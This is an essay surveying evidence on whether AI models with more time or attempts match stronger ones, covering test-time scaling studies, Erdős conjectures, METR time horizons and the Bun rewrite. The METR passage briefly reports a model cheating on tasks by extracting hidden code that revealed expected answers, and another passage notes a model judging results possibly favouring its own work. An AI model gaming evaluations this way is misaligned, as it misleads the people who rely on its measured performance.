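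A later Polymath project combined small steps with individual insights. In 2013, Yitang Zhang, who had worked alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by no more than 70 million. The Polymath group improved his method in small steps, reducing the number to 4,680. James Maynard then reached 600 with a different method, which Terence Tao also found independently. The group combined the new method with its own work and got down to 246. Its members might have found the method themselves with more time, but months of improvements to Zhang's proof had not brought the number as low as the new method did.

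In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who had a day to choose each move by vote. Kasparov won in 62 moves but said he had never put as much effort into a game. Very few of the voters could have given him any trouble alone. Four young experts recommended moves to them, and one of these, 15-year-old Irina Krush, coordinated much of the analysis. Most voters probably couldn't have found the best moves themselves, but they could often tell whose advice to follow.

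### Dividing work among AI agents

Language models make it easier to test factored cognition, because researchers can run as many copies as they can afford and control exactly what each copy sees. The language model GPT-3 couldn't do some arithmetic tasks directly, but in an early set of experiments, the AI research group EleutherAI got it to do them by splitting them up. However, people have known for centuries how to split up arithmetic.

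In 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues took this much further with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that was right on 99.9 percent of moves would make about a thousand mistakes. The researchers gave each copy of a small language model just one move to work out, and had copies vote on each move until one answer led by a set margin. The copies completed the puzzle without an error.

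If votes are independent and each is right 99.9 percent of the time, the chance that a wrong answer is the first to lead by three is about one in a billion, low enough that a million moves would probably contain no errors. But the researchers also told the model how to choose each move. The copies only had to apply that method reliably, whereas Yudkowsky had asked how agents like these could discover one.

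In research, nobody can supply the method in advance. *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, an informal report that Naskręcki produced with the help of an AI model, describes eleven separate attempts by a language model at a problem in seven steps, each needing a different insight. Only one attempt reached the right answer, although together the attempts covered most of the solution. To assemble a solution from the ten failures, someone would first have to work out which parts of each were correct.

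## Whether a weaker AI model with more time matches a stronger one

One model made all eleven attempts in Naskręcki's report, starting from scratch each time. Researchers can give such a model ten or a thousand times as much computation and test whether it matches a stronger model that answers once.

The model can use extra time to reason for longer, make repeated attempts, or revise its work by criticising an answer and writing a new one. Longer reasoning and revision are like giving one person more time, while repeated attempts are more like giving the question to many identical people who never speak to each other.

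### Making a model think for longer

A crude way to lengthen a model's reasoning is to add the word "Wait" whenever it is about to stop. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) tested this on five models with 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition. Two rounds of "Wait" raised one model's accuracy from 15.6 to 18.9 percent but left the best model at 77.8 percent. Most answers stayed the same, and the models often just repeated their earlier working. Other answers flipped back and forth. When asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, one model chose 9.11, switched to 9.8 after the first "Wait", and went back to 9.11 after the second.

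Wu also explains how a graph can exaggerate the value of extra reasoning. If researchers cut a model off early and then relax the limit, its accuracy climbs steeply, but only to the level it reaches when it stops on its own. Such a graph shows that interrupting the model lowers its accuracy, much as a short time limit harmed Gonthier's students.

Reinforcement learning lengthens reasoning more usefully. Developers have a model attempt many problems, then adjust it so that it becomes more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained this way, reasoned at greater length as training went on, and its accuracy also rose. But the training changed the model, so this is not a case of the same mind having more time.

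### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A 95 percent chance of at least one success takes about 300 attempts if p is 0.01 and about 30,000 if p is 0.0001, and no number of attempts is enough if p is zero.

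p is hardly ever zero, because a model that picks each token at random from all the possible ones has some chance of writing any text. But if a proof is 1,000 tokens long and the model has an even chance of picking the right token each time, it will write that proof about once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, which is as hopeless as Gödel's search through every string of symbols. There may be many ways to word the same proof, which improves the odds, but seldom by enough. So there is no sharp line between problems a language model cannot solve and problems that would take it too many attempts.

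A model's coverage is the share of problems it solves in at least one of several attempts. Bradley Brown and colleagues found in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) that coverage can keep rising through thousands of attempts. One model fixed 15.9 percent of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each, and produced a working fix for 56 percent with 250 attempts at each. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43 percent.

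A model's average success rate does not show how much it will gain from repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves an average of one problem in a set of 100 when it tries each once. If it has a 1 percent chance on every problem, 300 attempts at each would solve about 95 of them. If it always solves the same problem and never any other, 300 attempts at each would still solve only that one.

Real models fall somewhere in between. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, on 48 very hard mathematics problems. Each run solved six, and the two solved eight different problems between them. If the model had had a one-in-eight chance on every problem, two runs would have been expected to solve about 11. It seems to have had a good chance on a few problems and little or none on most, although the two runs used different software and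 the numbers are small.

### When a wrong answer passes the check

Making many attempts helps only if there is a way to tell which one is right. In mathematics, a proof checker can do this almost perfectly if the model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean. Programmers usually rely on tests, but a faulty program may pass them all.

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5 percent of wrong ones, and the model is right once in a hundred attempts. Out of 10,000 attempts, the checker accepts all 100 right answers and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 17 percent of the answers it accepts are right. Giving the model more time doesn't change this percentage, because further attempts add right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

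*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl et al., 2024) argues that imperfect checking limits how much repeated attempts can achieve. On two collections of programming problems, programs that passed the checks were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. The paper concludes that a weak enough model, even with unlimited computation, could never match a single attempt by a strong enough one.

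A later paper, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), seems to report the opposite, that stronger models' wrong answers pass a fixed check more often, perhaps because they are more plausible. Both findings can be true. If a strong model is right 60 percent of the time and the checker passes 15 percent of its mistakes, then out of every 100 attempts the checker accepts 60 right answers and 6 wrong ones. About 91 percent of the accepted answers are right, even though the checker misses three times as large a share of the mistakes as it does with the weaker model.

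A second checker can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the example with the weak model, an equally good and independent second check would let through only 0.25 percent of wrong answers, and 80 percent of the accepted answers would be right. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that AI judges may share blind spots, in which case adding judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass, just as adding voters can on a trap question.

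### Early comparisons of weak and strong models

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) gave one of the first careful estimates of how far extra thinking can make up for a weaker model. Jones trained programs of many sizes to play Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The programs choose moves by looking ahead, so he could vary how long each one thought. He found that a program with a tenth of the training computation of another played equally well if it had about 15 times as much computation during the game. By that rule, a program with a hundredth of the training computation would need about 225 times as much during the game.

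In Hex, a weaker program needs fairly little extra search to match a stronger one, which supports the view that minds differ in how much computation they need. But Hex is unusually well suited to this, because the program knows exactly what each move will do to the board and can tell for certain who has won, so extra search seldom misleads it.

In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues found a less regular trade-off between model size and extra computation for language models. They gave a small model extra computation on mathematics problems and compared it with a model about 14 times larger, keeping total computation equal. The small model could do better on problems it already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, extra computation helped it very little, and the computation was better used on the larger model. This fits the arithmetic above, because it takes far more attempts to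 substantially raise a one-in-a-million chance of success than a 20 percent chance.

### Five cheap models and an expensive one

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) made a broader comparison and counted every cost in dollars. Its test, SELF-POT, has 350 tasks covering competition mathematics, programming, errands that involve several apps, and jobs on a computer's command line. Five cheaper models were given between one and four times the budget for a single answer, while the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, answered once.

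The best of the cheaper models was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Kind of work | Flash, one attempt | Flash, best result with more computation | Opus 5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60 tasks) | 77% | 87% | 95% |
| Programming (100) | 99% | 99% | 93% |
| App workflows (160) | 49% | 51% | 93% |
| Command line (30) | 10% | 10% | 43% |

In mathematics, Flash did best when it wrote three answers, read them all and picked one. It solved 52 problems this way, compared with 46 at the first attempt and 57 for Opus, so it closed about half of the gap. The gain is not statistically significant after allowing for the number of comparisons that Yang and colleagues made. At peak prices, writing three answers and choosing one cost Flash 17.6 cents a problem, whereas Opus cost 10.3 cents and was right more often. Using Flash this way is cheaper than using Opus only at off-peak prices, which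 are about half the peak ones.

Flash's apparent win over Opus in programming did not come from extra time, since Flash scored 99 percent on its first attempt. Opus may have scored lower only because the test computer lacked numpy, a common software library that some of its programs needed. With numpy installed, Opus also scored 99 percent.

The weaker models often produced a right answer but failed to submit it. Qwen3-Next, another of the five, wrote at least one right answer to 38 of the mathematics problems but submitted one for only 30, one fewer than it had solved with a single attempt. GLM-5 wrote a working program for 88 of the programming tasks but submitted one for only 55. In most of the other 33, its judging step returned no usable choice. When Yang and colleagues instead chose the program that passed the most examples printed in the task, the same attempts yielded 87 correct submissions.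 So a model may produce a right answer but fail to recognise it, a problem that more attempts do not solve.

In the app workflows, a model cannot discard a bad attempt, because it cannot take back a message it has sent. The researchers therefore had models draft several plans and carry out only one. This raised Flash's total from 78 tasks to 82, while Opus completed 148. Having Flash review its progress after every two turns cut its total to 55. The results for some of the other models provide almost no evidence about the value of planning. MiniMax M2.5, for example, failed at some stage of the planning procedure in 159 of 160 workflows, usually before it had carried out any plan.

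Yang and colleagues ran each combination of model, method and task once, and never allowed more than four times the budget of a single answer. If a model has a 1 percent chance of completing a task, four attempts raise it to about 4 percent. Flash's results on workflows therefore don't show whether it could never do a task or would do it one time in a hundred.

Another test had no time limit. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems, powerful computers and internet access. DeepSeek V4 Pro worked for 19.5 hours on average and GLM-5.3 for 13.9, and both did poorly. GPT-6 Astra came first with a median time of 1.3 hours. Astra also judged the results and may have favoured its own work. Scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two-thirds of the time. Hours are also a poor measure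 of how much a system thinks, because some systems run on slower computers. Even so, the weaker systems clearly did not fail for lack of time.

### When more reasoning makes answers worse

Extra reasoning can turn right answers into wrong ones. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which this happens. In one, they tell the model that it has an apple and an orange, add irrelevant statements about probabilities, and ask how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it answered with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent when the researchers asked it to reason longer. Its written reasoning often reached the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

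Gema and colleagues also let models decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question, and sorted them by length. When the question contained five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1 was right in about 70 percent of its shortest answers and 30 percent of its longest. This is weaker evidence that long reasoning causes errors, because a model may write more when it is already confused. Accuracy did not decline in this way on ordinary arithmetic tests. The researchers designed their tasks to expose the weakness and tested models from 2025, so the results show that extra reasoning can lower accuracy but don't establish that it usually does.

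Whether longer reasoning hurts also depends on the model. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared short and long answers to the same problems from eight models. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right in 45 percent of its long answers and only 22 percent of its short ones. DeepSeek R1 did worse with long answers, getting 48 percent right, compared with 61 percent of its short ones. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the models were trained to reason. The same extra time may therefore help one model and hurt another, which would be hard to explain if they differed only in speed.

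Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, explain mathematically how this could happen. They study a much simplified language model that only has to work out the hidden weights in a formula from a list of examples, and that corrects its estimate at each reasoning step. They treat each independent direction in the data as a skill. In their formula, each step multiplies the remaining error by roughly 1 − λ/γ, where λ is how strongly the new task draws on a skill and γ is how strongly the training data covered it.

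If λ is half of γ, each step halves the error, so with enough steps the model gets as close to the truth as anyone likes. If λ is three times γ, each step multiplies the error by −2, so the model overshoots and ends up twice as far away on the other side. After five steps, the error is 32 times its original size. The model's corrections are the right size for the tasks it saw in training but too large for this one. Javanmard and colleagues confirmed the pattern in experiments with a larger model, GPT-2, but nobody knows how closely the reasoning of modern models resembles these corrections. Still, this is an exact example of a reasoner that does worse with more time because of what it has learned, not how fast it thinks.

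### Whether training adds ability or finds answers sooner

If a weak model could match a strong one by trying often enough, the strong model's only advantage might be finding the answer sooner. Yang Yue and colleagues argued something similar about reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), which compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models usually solved more problems when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts.

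An invented example shows how a weaker model can overtake a stronger one when both get more attempts. Before training, a model has a 2 percent chance per attempt of solving each of 100 problems. After training, it has a 90 percent chance on 50 of them and no chance on the rest. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves about 45 and the untrained one about 2. With 200 attempts at each, the trained model solves 50 and the untrained one about 98.

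Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made the models quicker to find solutions they could already reach, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. But teaching a model with the written reasoning of a stronger one did seem to extend what it could solve. By the definitions used here, a trained model that takes a better first step differs in quality, but if Yue and colleagues are right, the model without that training can make up for the difference with enough time.

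One objection is that the untrained models may have been guessing. Answers in the American competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63 percent chance of including the right one. When Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) required sound reasoning as well as a correct answer, the trained models stayed ahead however many attempts they allowed. But guessing cannot fully explain the untrained models' results, because Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming, where a random guess almost never works. They also read some of the untrained models' solutions to the hardest problems and found sound reasoning among them.

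Other researchers thought the training had been too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported in *ProRL* (2025) that it solved some logic puzzles that the original model had failed on every attempt. The longer training may have given the model a new ability, but the earlier failures don't prove that the original model could never have solved those puzzles. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 77 percent of the time.

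The two sides disagree partly about how many attempts to allow. If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt from one in a million to one in two, one person may call this a new ability and another may say that the model now finds an old solution sooner. The second description is accurate, but it is of little use to someone who can make only a hundred attempts. Both teams worked with open models from 2025, so neither result necessarily holds for models that developers have since trained in this way for much longer.

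### Unsolved mathematics

Unsolved problems are a good test of what extra computation can do, because a model cannot have memorised the solutions. If the model also has to write its proof in Lean, almost no wrong answer will pass. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, picked ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

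Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. These runs were unsystematic, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that they do not count towards Astra's score. Across all its attempts, Astra settled five of the 68 conjectures. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. Astra settled one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, and two others in one of three attempts each.

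The fifth concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two selections have the same sum. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number in any such set of n numbers is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this in two of its four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384. The $405 disproof came from the original run and was not counted there only because it exceeded the budget, so the score of two partly reflects the limit, as scores on a timed test do. Because that disproof came from the original run, some $200,000 of further attempts added only two conjectures to those Astra had settled the first time, or about $100,000 for each.

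Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and settled none. That is about three attempts per conjecture, which is too few to show that Astra can't settle them. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails three times in a row about 30 percent of the time, though Astra is very unlikely to have had odds that good on many of the 56.

The four weaker models did not have these extra attempts. Astra settled one of the conjectures for as little as $47, but each weaker model failed on it in a single attempt costing $300, about six times as much. Nobody has published results for them with a thousand times as much money. Their difficulty may also have been writing the proof in Lean rather than finding it. Epoch AI mentions an earlier AI proof about another of Erdős's problems that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical English and 1.2 million lines in Lean,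 mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

How a system organises its search can change how much a solution costs without changing which problems it solves. *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), a Russian news report, describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that settled nine of 353 formal statements drawn from Erdős's problems. The researchers later gave those nine to a much simpler system, in which a language model writes a proof, Lean checks it, and the model tries again. The simpler system also settled all nine but cost more on the hardest. This suggests that the systems differ in cost rather than ability, but the researchers already knew that a similar system could settle all nine. The comparison doesn't show whether either system could have settled the other 344.

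A stronger model soon solved more than Astra had with extra attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had settled 17 of the 68 conjectures by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions were among hundreds of proofs by an unreleased model that OpenAI had published earlier that month. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that this model solved at least 372 of about 4,000 problems. On average, a solution took as much computation as about three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. Astra's successful attempts on the Erdős conjectures had taken 5 to 84 hours.

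The hardest problems may have taken much longer than the average, and only 127 of the 372 solutions have computer-checked proofs. If the other solutions are correct, the new model settled within hours some conjectures that Astra had failed to settle in several attempts. Astra might still have settled them with enough attempts. OpenAI has not released data on the problems the new model failed to solve, so nobody outside the company can yet compare the two models' failures.

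## What follows for comparisons of people and machines

If its proofs hold up, OpenAI's unreleased model took hours to solve problems that mathematicians had left open for decades. Readers may conclude that the model does the same work as mathematicians but faster, that it does work very few people can do, or that it does work no person could do in any amount of time, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

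To show that a machine does the same work sooner than people, evaluators have to give both the same task, hold them to the same standard, and time them. The standard matters because an agent that writes a bad paper in a week has not done the work of a researcher who writes a good one in six months. The machine's time should include the hours people spend preparing the task and checking the result.

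To show that a machine does work few people can do, researchers have to compare it with specialists who have had a fair chance at the same problem. Some problems remain open because nobody has spent a week on them, so solving an open problem is good evidence only if able people have worked on it seriously.

It is much harder to show that no person could do the work, however long they had. A long record of human failure is not enough, nor is a calculation that would take a person 95 million years. A well-confirmed theory that people could not understand, however much they were taught, would be better evidence, but nobody has reported one.

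### Chip speed and the speed of thought

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that their figure of 10,000 times human speed concerns what is physically possible, so it isn't a measurement of present-day AI. They also say they are not predicting how many operations it takes to simulate a neuron. Their thousand switches in a row cover the signal a neuron sends, but not the computation that determines whether it sends one.

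A language model produces words far more slowly than its chip switches. If a chip runs at two billion cycles a second and a model on it writes 50 tokens (about 40 words) a second, each token takes 40 million cycles. The model is then about 40 times faster than a person who writes a word a second, not billions of times faster. A larger model on the same chip would usually write more slowly and give better answers.

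Writing speed also differs from speed of thought, because one reasoner may need many more words than another to reach the same conclusion. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents (models that use a computer to carry out multi-step tasks), reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They can often write a program in one go, and they have less to look up. By this report's definitions, taking fewer and better steps is a difference in quality, so only part of the agents' lead comes from speed.

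### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is given in hours, but it measures task difficulty. METR pays skilled people to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an agent attempt each task six times and uses the results to fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people need. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the agent has an even chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon might need only half an hour for a task that takes people two hours.

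Even a long time horizon cannot show that a machine does what no person could, because people have already done most of the tasks. A large amount of work also does not make a task long. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide them up. It is more interested in tasks such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another fault.

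GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A month later, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

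In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some of the models' abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

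### How often the machine succeeds

Most jobs require better than an even chance of success. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) notes that GPT-5's horizon drops from 2 hours and 17 minutes at a 50 percent success rate to 25 minutes at 80 percent. Extrapolating from these two points with a logistic curve, the kind METR fits, and the logarithm of task length gives a horizon of less than four minutes at 95 percent. METR says that measuring very high reliability would take many more short tasks, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result.

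GPT-5's chance of success varies among two-hour tasks, so it isn't 50% on each one. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help mainly with the tasks it sometimes completes, though six failures on a task don't show that GPT-5 could never complete it.

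Tests may also be easier than real work. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons measured this way greatly exaggerate what AI can do in actual research. OpenAI's figures partly support him. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 percent in March. The agents succeed at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring a model's training, but only 25 percent of those that involve writing code for the systems that run models.

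These hours are not directly comparable with METR's. METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who already knows the code might do the same task much faster. Three hours of an OpenAI researcher's work may therefore be harder than three hours in METR's tests. Computers can also score METR's tasks, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

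### When both sides get longer

An earlier METR test, RE-Bench (2024), compared agents directly with human experts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven machine-learning engineering problems with automatic scoring and time limits. The agents did better than the experts when both had two hours, and worse when both had much longer.

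Speed alone cannot explain this reversal. If the agents had taken the same steps as the experts, only faster, they would have stayed ahead unless both sides reached the same limit, and the experts could never have overtaken them. The experts must therefore have made better use of the extra hours. But these agents were from 2024, and the result does not show when experts would overtake today's agents, or whether they still would.

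### A year's programming in eleven days

In May 2026, copies of an AI model translated Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original program had 535,496 lines, and the translation took 11 days. Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The model's work cost around $165,000 at list prices.

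Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, and nobody did the translation by hand to check his estimate. The evidence that the translation works is better. It passed all of Bun's roughly 60,000 existing tests, and Sumner says he has fixed the 19 faults it is known to have introduced. Willison (2026) looked inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found convincing signs that it was running the translated version of Bun.

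The copies did the same work sooner, but each one may not have worked any faster than an engineer. About 64 of them ran at once at the peak. If that many had run day and night for 11 days, they would have put in nearly 17,000 hours, while three engineers put in about 6,000 hours in a year. Many of the copies' hours went into checking, since at least two of them reviewed whatever another had written. But much of the gain must have come from running so many copies around the clock.

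This was possible because the work was easy to divide. Bun already consisted of 1,448 separate files, and the tests showed when a piece was wrong. But the copies at first undid one another's changes, until Sumner had their instructions changed. He had also decided to translate everything at once and keep the program's existing structure, and had spent about three hours working out with the model how to translate Zig patterns into Rust ones.

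According to Sumner, the realistic alternative was not to translate Bun at all, because he would never have stopped other work on it for a year. Speed therefore made the project possible in practice by shortening it to a time he could accept.

### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents work that no automatic test can score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each one, with $3,000 to spend on the model and access to powerful computers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, and rejected both.

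The agents could do the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines, and people had to fix only one software fault. Nine of eleven researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the agents drew poor conclusions from their experiments. One tested a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data from a model's internal workings and, when these failed, concluded that no such method would work.

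The two agents finished in days, while the authors had taken months, but the agents did not produce the same work. Lack of time was not the reason. One agent had planned to explore different approaches for 42 hours but settled on one after five, and both spent less than half of their budget for using the model. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and pointed out many of the weaknesses that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

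Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written what they were grading. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues got similar results when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol. Stronger models have come out since, though METR's findings in November suggest that judgement is still a weakness.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts are a better candidate for work that few people can do, but mathematicians have not finished checking them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error ruined an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

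By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The share was about a third in an earlier count. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A proof in Lean may also differ from the paper that comes with it. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen compared the paper with the Lean proof and found that they did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, but someone who studies the paper is not studying the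 proof that the computer checked.

Some of the 722 manuscripts are very hard to read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could make no sense of a paper on one of his favourite problems. Bad writing is a more likely explanation than the machine understanding something people cannot. Another mathematician, Roland Bauerschmidt, called some of the texts AI slop. People have had only a few weeks to turn the proofs into good explanations, far too little time to conclude that nobody could.

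It is also unclear how hard all the problems were. Because the questions are so specialised, several mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of them itself. If so, perhaps nobody had ever tried to answer those.

A later result could be stronger evidence. On October 26, OpenAI said that its model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns problems that require choosing yes or no for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions. It implies that in the worst cases, the time any method needs grows exponentially with n. A disproof would not necessarily make these problems easy, but it could greatly reduce the time needed to solve them. With 100 variables, for example, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, while 2 to the power of √n is 1,024.

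Computer scientists have relied on the hypothesis in hundreds of papers since 1999. Inc. Russia reports that two of its developers, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are checking the disproof with Ryan Williams, another specialist. If the disproof is correct, the model found a method that the leading experts had thought could not exist. Those experts could still learn the method, so it would not be an example of something no person could do.

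### Research with slower staff

The "slow corporation", a thought experiment from 2025, is about how much AI research would speed up with faster machines. It compares a real AI company with an imagined one that has the same total computing power but fewer researchers and less time. The imagined company might have a fifth of the staff and a week instead of a year, with 52 times as many chips to make up for the shorter time. Most people would expect it to achieve far less. The argument is that if fewer and slower researchers hold back progress this much, more and faster ones should speed it up a great deal.

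But less thinking can slow research even when more thinking would not speed it up. If research requires thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, and a company has just enough of both, halving the thinking halves its progress and doubling the thinking adds nothing. A defender of the argument can reply that real companies would have exactly the right balance only by coincidence, and that better thinking gets more out of each experiment, as it did for the person looking for a contaminated sample.

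METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic to try to measure the effect. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it concluded that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but is very uncertain about that share. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the report, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgement.

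Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treats this as very weak evidence and points out that a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. At OpenAI, 101 research employees said what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team. If output is proportional to the number of people, the agents would have to make everyone who stayed at least two-thirds more productive. The choice was hypothetical, so this is also a guess.

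Faster coding may not lead to much more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching increase in downloads. This would happen if a little over a third of the work on a release became 2.8 times faster and the rest took as long as before. The lack of a matching increase in downloads suggests another limit, since people may have no use for more software.

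### Faster and cheaper, or better

Much of this evidence fits the view that machines are chiefly faster and cheaper. In the Bun translation, a person chose the approach and the copies carried it out. OpenAI's researchers say the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people, though one said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the models at telling which ideas were worth pursuing, but he was not at all sure this would last. But the machines are not always cheap. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day.

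The mathematical results are harder to explain by speed. Even if the model thought 1,000 times faster than a person, the three hours of reasoning that OpenAI reports for an average result would equal about a year and a half of full-time human work. Mathematicians have together spent far longer on the best-known open problems. If a model solves one of these with so little reasoning, it has probably taken better steps than they did, perhaps because it knows more of the literature than any one of them.

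But the hours a machine takes can understate how much thinking it did. OpenAI says the Navier–Stokes solution took about 88 hours, plus 17 to write it in Lean and check it. Two mathematicians who accuse the company of using their ideas, which it denies, estimate that the computing cost around $15 million. If they are right, the model used about $170,000 of computing an hour, so a very large number of copies must have been running at once.

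The model also had about 4,000 problems to try. A mathematician who spent a month on each would need more than 300 years. Among thousands of open problems, some could probably be solved by a known method if anybody thought to try it, and a fast worker will find more of these than a slow one. So even when a machine finds solutions that experts missed, some of its success may come from speed. Mathematicians can't yet say how much, because they have read too few of the correct solutions closely enough to see which ones needed a new idea.
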